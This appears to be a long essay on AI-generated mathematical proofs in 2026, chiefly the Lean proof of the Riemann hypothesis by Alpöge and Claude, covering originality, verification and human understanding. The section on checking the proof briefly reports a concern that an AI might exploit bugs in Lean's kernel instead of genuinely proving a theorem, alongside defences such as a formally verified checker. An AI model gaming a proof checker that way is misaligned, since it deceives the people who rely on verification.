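A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of research in months. He cited the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, whose proof also had to rule out every possible arrangement and used techniques that did not exist when Kepler made the conjecture.

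Fortnow has good reasons to say that nobody has a promising approach, but he is less convincing about what AI will be unable to find. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had admitted that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and said he had given up predicting what it would prove next. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP used almost none of the geometric methods that people had developed for the problem, so the lack of a promising human approach does not rule out an AI proof.

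## Do the AI proofs contain new ideas, or known ideas combined?

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP mostly adapts techniques that mathematicians already had. Whether it contains anything new depends on what we count as a new idea. A sceptic could exclude combinations of known ideas, but people have won the highest prizes in mathematics for them.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an accepted framework, and changing the framework. Mathematics has good examples of each.

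In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao proved, by combining and extending known ideas, that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Endre Szemerédi had proved in 1975 that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers has such sequences, but the primes thin out too much for his theorem to apply. Green and Tao used other people's work on gaps between primes to place the primes inside a larger, random-looking set, of which they make up a positive share. They then extended Szemerédi's theorem to any set that makes up a positive share of a random-looking set of this kind.

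In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard improved a 1940 limit on how many exceptions the Riemann hypothesis could have. They studied the same sums as their predecessors and found a better way to bound them. Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* described the result and noted that mathematicians had no idea how to prove the hypothesis itself.

A new idea can change the framework of a subject. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai dropped Euclid's assumption that only one parallel to a line passes through a given point, and developed a consistent geometry in which there are many.

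These kinds overlap, and nobody ranks mathematicians by them. Green and Tao's proof was one reason Tao won the Fields Medal, although its main ingredients were old. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. The second standard is the right one for a model that has read much of the literature, because Aletheia's "new" solutions to Erdős problems often turned out to exist already.

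### From unit distances to the Unique Games Conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is 1/√5, two points are one unit apart when they are one spacing apart in one direction and two in the other. Most points then have eight such neighbours, which makes about 4*n* pairs. Finer grids can give more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and OpenAI's model disproved this in May 2026.

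OpenAI wrote, in a statement that Human Progress reprinted, that the disproof had already inspired further work in mathematics and theoretical computer science. This is a company's opinion of its own result, but it is relevant evidence, because an argument that other people can use for something else probably contains a valuable idea. In Boden's terms, the disproof is at least exploration, because the model found something in ordinary plane geometry that Erdős had guessed was not there.

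The August result about soficity has a more doubtful claim to originality. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and it is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic because a clock with enough hours imitates any finite stretch of them. Since Mikhail Gromov introduced this property in 1999, nobody had found a group without it. OpenAI's model proved that one exists, but its proof is one of the two from August that drew complaints about using recent ideas without credit.

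If the complaints are justified, people had done much of the work for the soficity proof and the model completed it. Leaving out the credit would be a fault in any author, but finishing what others have nearly finished is normal. Ellenberg and Gijswijt did much the same with the cap set bound, and mathematicians admired them for it. The soficity proof would therefore be weaker evidence of invention, but it would still resemble human work.

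The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. OpenAI's proof from September 2026 shows that they can, because the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. The official statement of the problem allows a smooth outside force, so this counts as a solution. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that OpenAI said its model had helped it solve the problem, and that this claim set off a controversy about credit. The proof is one of the most important results of the year, but the dispute makes it a poor test of whether AI has new ideas. A breakthrough could have come from a person, with the agents doing the enormous calculation that followed, or the other way round.

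Specialists' comments point most clearly to new ideas in the case of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose that many unknowns each take a value from 0 to 100, and that each condition fixes the difference between two of them modulo 101. If all the conditions can hold at once, finding the values is easy, because guessing one unknown determines every unknown connected to it, and there are only 101 guesses to try. But if only 99% of the conditions can hold, working outward from a guess soon reaches a condition that should fail, and every value derived from it may be wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish systems in which nearly all the conditions can hold from systems in which almost none can.

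Researchers prove hardness results like this by translating a problem already known to be hard into a system of conditions. They usually write its solution in a highly redundant code, so that a false solution breaks many conditions instead of a few. The difficulty is finding a code that does this with conditions of such a simple form. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. The general strategy is decades old, so the proof is exploration and not a change of framework, but most mathematicians would still call the construction a new idea.

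### The zero-free strip

For a number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and at *s* = 2 it equals π²/6. Leonhard Euler showed that it also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros, which the Clay Mathematics Institute calls "non-obvious", have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that those real parts are all 1/2.

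Each of these zeros contributes a wave to the count of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The standard smooth formula gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and in general it cannot be much larger than the square root of the number we count up to. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors.

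Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver that narrows towards the edge of the region. OpenAI's October release contained a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the region, as Leech and colleagues point out. Ignoring slower-growing factors, it guarantees roughly the first 10 digits of the estimate for the number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, while the full hypothesis guarantees about 47.

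*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) summarises the proof, which calculates one average in two ways. The average comes from the coefficients of a cubic theta function, a highly symmetric function related to cubes. The first calculation uses this symmetry to show that the average is at most about *Z*^(3/16), where *Z* measures how much the average covers. The second breaks the average into pieces, the main one containing 1 divided by a relative of the zeta function. Each zero of that relative contributes about *Z*^(β − 11/16) to the main piece, where β is the zero's real part. The two calculations agree only if β − 11/16 is at most 3/16, which means β is at most 7/8. Most of the work is in showing that the other pieces cannot cancel a contribution that is too large, and the proof has to establish a weaker limit of 11/12 before it can reach 7/8.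 The result then carries over to the zeta function itself.

Specialists described the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as a combination of known ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a result to require new concepts, but it did not. The proof's text describes its contribution in similarly modest terms, as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. However, the proof does contain a new sieve, a tool for isolating numbers with particular prime factors.

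None of this made the result less important. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof also used, said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the result. Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

Four days after the release, Baiying Liu, with help from GPT-6.1 Sol, lowered the limit from 0.875 to about 0.874957 by adjusting the proof's parameters. He also proved that no choice of parameters in his version of the argument can lower it further. Lowering the limit to 1/2 would take much stronger estimates or a different idea, and the proof Alpöge announced six weeks later used a different approach.

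### Stepanov's argument for finite fields

That proof derives from a proof of a simpler Riemann hypothesis, about equations in modular arithmetic. For example, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 modulo 5 has eight solutions among the 25 possible pairs, while about five would be expected by chance. For equations of this type modulo a prime *p*, the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, which is about 4.5 here. As in the Riemann hypothesis for primes, the error is at most roughly a square root. Helmut Hasse proved this bound in the 1930s, and André Weil extended it to all curves in the 1940s, using a good deal of theory. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a far more elementary method.

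Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even when each zero is counted as many times as it is repeated. This count is the zero's multiplicity. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has degree 3, and its only zero, 1, has multiplicity 3. To bound the number of values of *x* for which *x*³ + *x* + 1 is a nonzero square, Stepanov constructs a nonzero polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity at least *m* at each of them. If there are *N* such values, they count as at least *mN* zeros, so *N* is at most the polynomial's degree divided by *m*.

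High multiplicity makes this bound sharp. The polynomial's degree is about *m* times the expected count, *p*/2, plus an overhead proportional to *p*. Dividing by *m* reduces the overhead to about *p*/*m*. For *p* near 10,000, the overhead is about 10,000 when *m* = 1, which makes the bound useless, and about 100 when *m* = 100. A much larger *m* does not help because another part of the overhead grows with *m*, so the best choice is about √*p*.

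This gives only an upper bound. But the same method also shows that not much more than half of the *p* possible values of *x* give a non-square. The two counts together make up nearly all *p* values, so each must be close to half.

### Theta lifts in place of repeated zeros

Stepanov's method has no obvious counterpart for the ordinary primes. We can recognise a repeated zero by differentiating, since (*x* − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 1, but a whole number such as 5 has nothing to differentiate.

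Number theorists have a substitute for the step that compares zeros with degree. Just as a nonzero polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree, a nonzero whole number divisible by high powers of primes must be large. For instance, a positive number divisible by 2¹⁰ and 3⁵ is at least 248,832. But number theorists lacked a method for building numbers with enough divisibility, like Stepanov's method for building polynomials with enough repeated zeros.

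Alpöge and Claude's proof uses theta functions for this. The simplest theta function is the series 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers. If we multiply it by itself, the coefficient of *q*⁵ is 8, which is the number of ways to write 5 as an ordered sum of two squares, counting positive and negative roots separately. Theta functions have many hidden symmetries, and mathematicians call functions with symmetries of this general kind automorphic forms. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one set of symmetries into a form with another. It multiplies the first form by a theta function that has both sets of symmetries, then averages over the first set.

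One can lift the result repeatedly to make a chain. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the decisive idea was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of lifts whose length grows with the problem. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, so for the primes up to a million it has about a thousand. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length and expected it to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In hindsight, the length matches Stepanov's argument, where the best multiplicity is about √*p*.

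The chain leads to a statement about a weighted sum over primes, the total of *Λ*(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) for all *n* up to *y*. Here *Λ*(*n*) is the natural logarithm of *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. A smooth formula approximates this total very closely. For *y* = 10, the total is 9.114 and the formula gives 9.092. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the difference stays within about 0.046√*y*, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code.

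The same guide divides the argument into three steps:

1. The theta lifts, together with results about Galois representations and other parts of number theory, give a ceiling for positive combinations of such differences. The ceiling is only slightly higher than √*y*. It holds throughout certain windows, such as from 10⁴ to 10⁶, and there are windows of this kind as far out as we like.
2. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like *y*^0.6. Far enough out, the wave would have to rise through the ceiling in some window. Since the ceiling can be as close to √*y* as we like, no zero can have a real part above 1/2.
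3. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so a zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right. There are none to the right, so all of them are on the line.

The second and third steps use well-understood mathematics, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. Baiying Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, following a shorter arrangement by Luke Sernau of Anthropic. One part of Liu's proof uses the theta lifts to put an upper bound on the volume of a cell in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A later part gives a lower bound for a determinant, which measures the same kind of volume. As in Stepanov's argument, the conclusion comes from comparing an upper bound with a lower bound.

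Other mathematicians have begun to explain the proof. Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, spoke about it to hundreds of mathematicians on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound, which is the long part of the argument and is not yet easy to present.

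### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge had been making plans for the problem since he was a student. In August 2026 he and Furman proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros are on the line, a result cited in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). Brian Conrey had proved the best-known earlier result of this type, which was two-fifths. Proving that a share of the zeros is on the line, however large the share, cannot rule out exceptions, so the November proof needed a different approach.

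Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. Claude compiled it after searching through the record of their work. The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes an argument about Siegel zeros, one possible kind of exception to the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge recognises it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity |
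| 9 October | For a curve with extra symmetry, repeated derivatives of a theta function prove to be divisible by high powers of certain primes |
| From 19 October | Work on a simpler setting, where a new argument about signs proves the finite-field hypothesis |
| 20 October | The work turns to the weighted sum over ordinary primes |
| 16 November | The proof covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences |
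| 20 November | Alpöge releases the Lean code |

Alpöge says he supplied the direction. He saw the connection to Stepanov, chose to combine two different ideas from the simpler setting, and guided Claude to the situation where they might work for the ordinary primes. He and Claude found they could get a multiplicity of two, and he was then confident that more lifts would give a higher multiplicity. But this led them into the theory of automorphic forms with large groups of symmetries, where he says he has little mastery and "Claude far outpaced me". He credits Claude with the length of the chain of reasoning, dozens of other surprising steps, and the technical work in the areas he did not know. When he announced the proof, he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

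The proof is therefore joint work, in which the person had the first idea and the AI had at least one of the decisive ones. This is one participant's account, and Alpöge had reasons to emphasise Claude's part because he works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the announcement. He also had reasons to emphasise his own part, yet he gave Claude most of the praise for the final stage. His account of who did what is credible in outline, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have found the connection to Stepanov if nobody had pointed it out.

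OpenAI's model wrote the argument about Siegel zeros that served as the starting point. Alpöge saw what it resembled, and Claude helped turn the resemblance into a proof. It's no longer possible to divide the ideas in such a sequence neatly between humans and machines.

### How people checked the proof

Alpöge released only Lean code, in 175,187 files, so people had to rely on computers to check the proof before anyone understood it. The check depended on Lean's kernel being free of errors, and possible errors there had become a more serious concern during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI had become very good at finding bugs, and that people had found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. He says some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he had not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. That summer,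 he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

On the day of the announcement, Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled all the files without errors and began publishing his results. His page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independently written checker nanoda accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes. By then con-leche had also accepted it.

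The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers had accepted every step. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy containing only the raw proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected the result. Maier reports that some of the slower checks were still running on 22 November, and that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he was waiting for one.

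On 25 November Sernau and colleagues posted a version of the proof more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, including con-leche, and all six accepted it. The chance that all these programs share an error that affects both versions is negligible. Liu's written proof adds a different kind of support because it relies only on published mathematics and does not refer to the Lean code.

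### Recombination or invention?

Some of the evidence suggests that the Riemann proof recombined known ideas on a scale that no person could manage. Stepanov's method dates from 1969, theta lifts are about as old, and Liu could write out the proof using existing literature. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between them joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for the other four proofs, which were OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and proofs of three theorems that people had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

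This fits what mathematicians have said about AI proofs, but the measurement is rough. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, assigned steps to fields automatically from the names of files and results. The Riemann proof was also extremely long, and a longer proof has more chances to move between fields. Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem, especially since the other AI proof did not stand out in the same way.

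Mathematicians working together have also combined ideas on a very large scale. Roughly a hundred contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that hardly anyone knows in full. It seems to be new for one mathematician and an AI to draw on so many specialities within six weeks.

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison is fair in one respect, since every theorem follows from the axioms and the difficulty is in finding the path. But a chess program has a short list of legal moves at each turn and a formula for judging positions. Nobody gave Claude a list that included "use √*X* theta lifts". Trying combinations blindly would be very unlikely to produce that idea, and Alpöge says it made sense because of what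 multiplicity does in Stepanov's argument. This looks much more like reasoning by analogy than brute force.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first took the move for a mistake and later admired it. In Boden's terms it was exploration, because AlphaGo found something within the existing rules of Go that people had missed for centuries. The chain of theta lifts is similar, because number theorists already had the lifts and a reason to want multiplicity, but apparently nobody had thought of using the lifts to supply it.

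In March 2026 Tao had said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, but it does contain a connection of the sort Tao described. If a person had made this connection, few people would object that Stepanov's polynomials and theta lifts were already known, just as few people criticize Green and Tao for using Szemerédi's theorem.

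The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The zero-free strip is the clearest example of recombination, and the soficity proof may be another. The Unique Games proof is the clearest example of invention. The Riemann proof supports both readings, because almost all its parts are old but it combines them in a new way. By the standards people apply to each other's work, at least the Unique Games and Riemann proofs contain new ideas, although some of those in the Riemann proof were Alpöge's.

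There is no comparable evidence that AI has changed a mathematical framework. Each of these results answers a question that people had asked, in terms that people had defined. The task partly explains this, since a model that has to prove a given statement gets no credit for proposing a better question. But it isn't the whole explanation, because work on an old question can also lead to a new framework. Évariste Galois was studying which equations can be solved with roots when he began to examine the symmetries of their solutions, and so helped to create group theory. It may also be too early to tell. Lobachevsky published his geometry in 1829, and most mathematicians took no notice of it until the 1860s. If one of the constructions from October 2026 is the start of a new theory, people may need to work with it for years before they recognise that.

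## Which parts of mathematical research do people still do?

By December 2026 AI could prove difficult theorems and check long proofs, but people still chose most of the questions, introduced most of the concepts and did much of the explaining. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports rough agreement at a symposium in May that the hardest tasks still fell to people, namely defining the right concepts, deciding which questions matter and understanding why a proof works. Most of the famous AI proofs came after that meeting, so this view may already be out of date for some of these tasks.

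### Proving and checking

Some leading mathematicians already give parts of their proofs to AI. *From Solvers to Research* collects their public statements. One of the four 2026 Fields medallists has discussed using AI to prove lemmas. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, says he uses it to speed up routine work but checks the output himself. As of December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, an earlier medallist, had found it useful mainly for writing and transcription.

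AI can also find errors in human proofs quickly. On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalized hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that people using AI models had reported problems to Vakil about eight hours after he posted it. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Many of the 293 may be slips that Masullo would have corrected, since Vakil posted the draft a year earlier than planned, but the reliance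 on that step is a much more serious flaw.

People still have to judge whether a formal statement means the same as the informal one. Kevin Buzzard asks four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof, and this is the only one that programs cannot settle.

### Questions, conjectures and theories

People posed nearly all the questions that AI has answered, often decades earlier. AI has had some part in choosing among them. For example, AI systems ranked the list of open problems that Leech and colleagues used to judge the importance of OpenAI's October results. But ranking known questions is easier than thinking of a new one that other people will want to answer.

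Computers have made conjectures since at least the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti looked for patterns in the numerical properties of networks. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two directly joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR also produced definitions. It defined a refactorable number as a whole number divisible by the number of its divisors, such as 12, which has six divisors. Two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name.

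Computers have been able to produce conjectures and definitions for some time. The hard part is picking out the few that deserve attention, because a program can easily generate thousands of true but dull statements.

Current models show some of this judgement inside proofs. Claude was guessing what would work when it suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts before anyone had a proof, and the Unique Games proof needed a new construction. A model that guesses well during a proof may also be able to propose good questions of its own, but the large releases of 2026 did not test this.

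Tsimerman expects AI to do this work soon. Plus Maths reports that he ended his Fields Medal lecture in July by predicting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. A few days earlier, he had announced that he was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind. His prediction deserves attention because he knows both research mathematics and the tools, but it doesn't describe anything AI had already done.

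Building a theory is different from proving a theorem, even when both answer the same question. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula made of arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Galois then explained which equations have such a formula and why. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

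Most AI results of 2026 are closer to Abel's. The best sign of a new theory would be that other mathematicians use its definitions on problems it was not made for. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method of the Riemann proof to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, so far assuming three published theorems. But Alpöge had expected that extension when he announced the proof, so it is an obvious next step and not yet a sign of a wider theory.

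Alpöge thinks that some of the theory is missing. According to McBurnett, Alpöge takes any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the proof is long partly because mathematicians lack definitions that would shorten it.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with no written version. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a text of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too unreadable to post. Three days later he said that the page count was a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

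The text was also badly written. Alpöge says its first theorem began with an explanation that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2.

In a news report of 24 November, quoted by McBurnett, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By then people had begun to produce shorter accounts, nearly all with the help of AI. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a guide, and posted the first version the day after the announcement. Sernau and colleagues used Claude to rewrite the Lean code. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a readable account.

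| Version | Length | Is it a complete proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge's Lean code, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, 21–22 November | 164 pages, then 265 | No, it leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved |
| Sernau's readable Lean edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's compact Lean edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | No, it lists the steps it takes on trust |
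| Rubinstein's outline of the shorter proof, by 30 November | 45 pages | No |

The version of Sernau's code written for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not always easier to follow.

Buzzard's remark was fair at the time but soon became too pessimistic. Specialists now know the plan of the argument and have Baiying Liu's written version of it, and Rubinstein's guide works through the simplest case of the construction in full. People still lack a short explanation of why the main estimate, the bound on sums over primes, is true. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected distilling the ideas to take years.

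Other AI proofs have been much easier to absorb. In July 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network with no link whose loss would disconnect it has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. For example, the loops around a cube's six faces together use each of its twelve edges twice. Williamson lists an exposition by the mathematician Sang-il Oum that appeared the same month. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. One, a proof about fluids, was readable, another was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

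### What is wrong with AI's explanations?

The most detailed criticism is in Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". Its spelling, grammar and formatting are nearly perfect, but it often dwells on trivial steps and rushes or even obscures the new and interesting ones. It also often omits how a result relates to earlier work. The referees of First Proof's second round had made much the same complaints.

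Tao expects AI to improve at this, but he also thinks that a proof can be *too* smooth. When people write up an argument they found hard, they tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out. This is a plausible account of how experts learn, but it rests on the experience of one very unusual reader, and many students must have met the same difficulties and given up.

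Tao also complains that current AI tools show little of how they reached a result. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his advice that authors should describe what worked and what didn't. Alpöge published Claude's timeline of the work on the Riemann proof, but warned that, for the parts he did not know well, he was paraphrasing Claude's summary, which might make no sense.

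Experts still do much of the explaining. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Fields Medallist Martin Hairer asks authors to trace the sources of AI-generated text, check it carefully for errors and rewrite it in their own words. Williamson recalls that he and his colleagues spent several days working out what AlphaEvolve's program for hypercubes meant.

### Is a checked proof enough?

Solving a hard problem used to also produce a new technique, a group of people who knew how to use it, and eventually a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore give the credit to whoever solved the problem first and expect the rest to follow. Tao thinks this no longer works because AI can supply the solution without the rest. He compares it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

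Tao divides problem solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He considers the last stage, when a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable. Engineers and physicists learn mathematics from textbooks, not from the latest research papers, and AI models have learned from the same standard theories. As AI speeds up the first two stages, unexplained proofs will pile up. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks.

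Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it. By this standard Alpöge's proof was incomplete on 20 November, since he had not mastered large parts of it. Sernau, Rubinstein and the others could start work at once only because Alpöge released the code anyway. The rule makes sense for journals, but applying it to every public release would delay the digestion that Tao wants to encourage.

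De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether such a thing deserves to be called a proof. A mathematician can check an ordinary proof without trusting anybody, and it contains ideas that people can pass on and use elsewhere. Human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that someone could in principle fill in every step formally. This makes a formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede want a different ideal, in which a proof must be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight.

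They are right that 17 million lines of code provide little of what mathematicians usually want from a proof, but "empty" is too strong, because many uses of a theorem depend only on its being true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Everyone can now rely on Miller's test, whether or not they understand Alpöge and Claude's argument. A slower test from 2002 was already guaranteed to be right without the hypothesis. Romero (2026) makes the general point in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we can know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why.

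Mathematics can also become intelligible later, with AI's help. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whose essay McBurnett discusses, imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof discloses that he has worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July. AI helped write most of the shorter versions of the Riemann proof, which is some evidence for their view.

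This debate is older than language models. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston rejected the idea that mathematicians have a production quota of theorems. Collas (2026) quotes his alternative: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston had learned this in the 1970s, when he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so fast that other mathematicians left the field. Much remained to be discovered, but his papers were hard to follow for anyone without his background. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he put far more effort into teaching people how he thought.

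A single person could therefore cause the trouble that Tao now expects from AI. Thurston's essay also shows that mathematicians had the goal of understanding before 2026, so they did not invent it then to protect their jobs. But a person does not have to write the explanation. An AI-written text that helps people think more clearly about primes meets Thurston's standard.

### A gap in ability or a statement of values?

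When people say that understanding is still a human task, they may mean that AI cannot yet explain its proofs well, which could change as models improve. They may instead mean that mathematics has not progressed until people understand the proof. This second claim is about what people want, so it would hold however good the models became. Tao's fourth stage is partly of this second kind. He says that authors and their tools cannot bring about acceptance on their own, because it consists of other mathematicians choosing to use a result.

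The clearest evidence of AI's ability would be a short AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists adopted and taught without rewriting it. Nobody has produced one yet, but there have been steps towards it. Liu's written proof follows an arrangement that Sernau made with Claude. An internal version of Claude also produced the earlier result that over two-thirds of the zeros are on the critical line, which Alpöge and Furman verified. Three weeks after the announcement, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri gave a talk on the result for a general mathematical audience at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. This shows that a specialist was willing to teach a theorem that AI had found, but not that he relied on an explanation AI had written.

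A controlled experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could give graduate students either an expert's account of a recent proof or an AI's, without telling them which, and ask them to use the proof's method on a new problem. If Tao is right about overly smooth writing, the students with the AI's account should find it easier to read but do worse on the problem. If they did equally well and mathematicians still insisted on a human author, their objection would be about values.

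The same approach would work for conjectures. Specialists could rank new conjectures from people and AI without knowing which were which, and researchers could check five years later which had led to further work. Testing definitions would take longer, because the evidence would be whether other mathematicians used them in their papers.

Some theorems may have no short explanation. The whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The known proof that it is impossible, which Williamson mentions, is a 200-terabyte computer calculation. Mathematicians have simplified the proof of the four-colour theorem, but the 1997 version still needed a computer to check 633 configurations. If neither people nor AI can explain the central estimate of the Riemann proof after years of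 trying, the reason may be that the theorem has no short explanation.

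## How well did people forecast from the early results?

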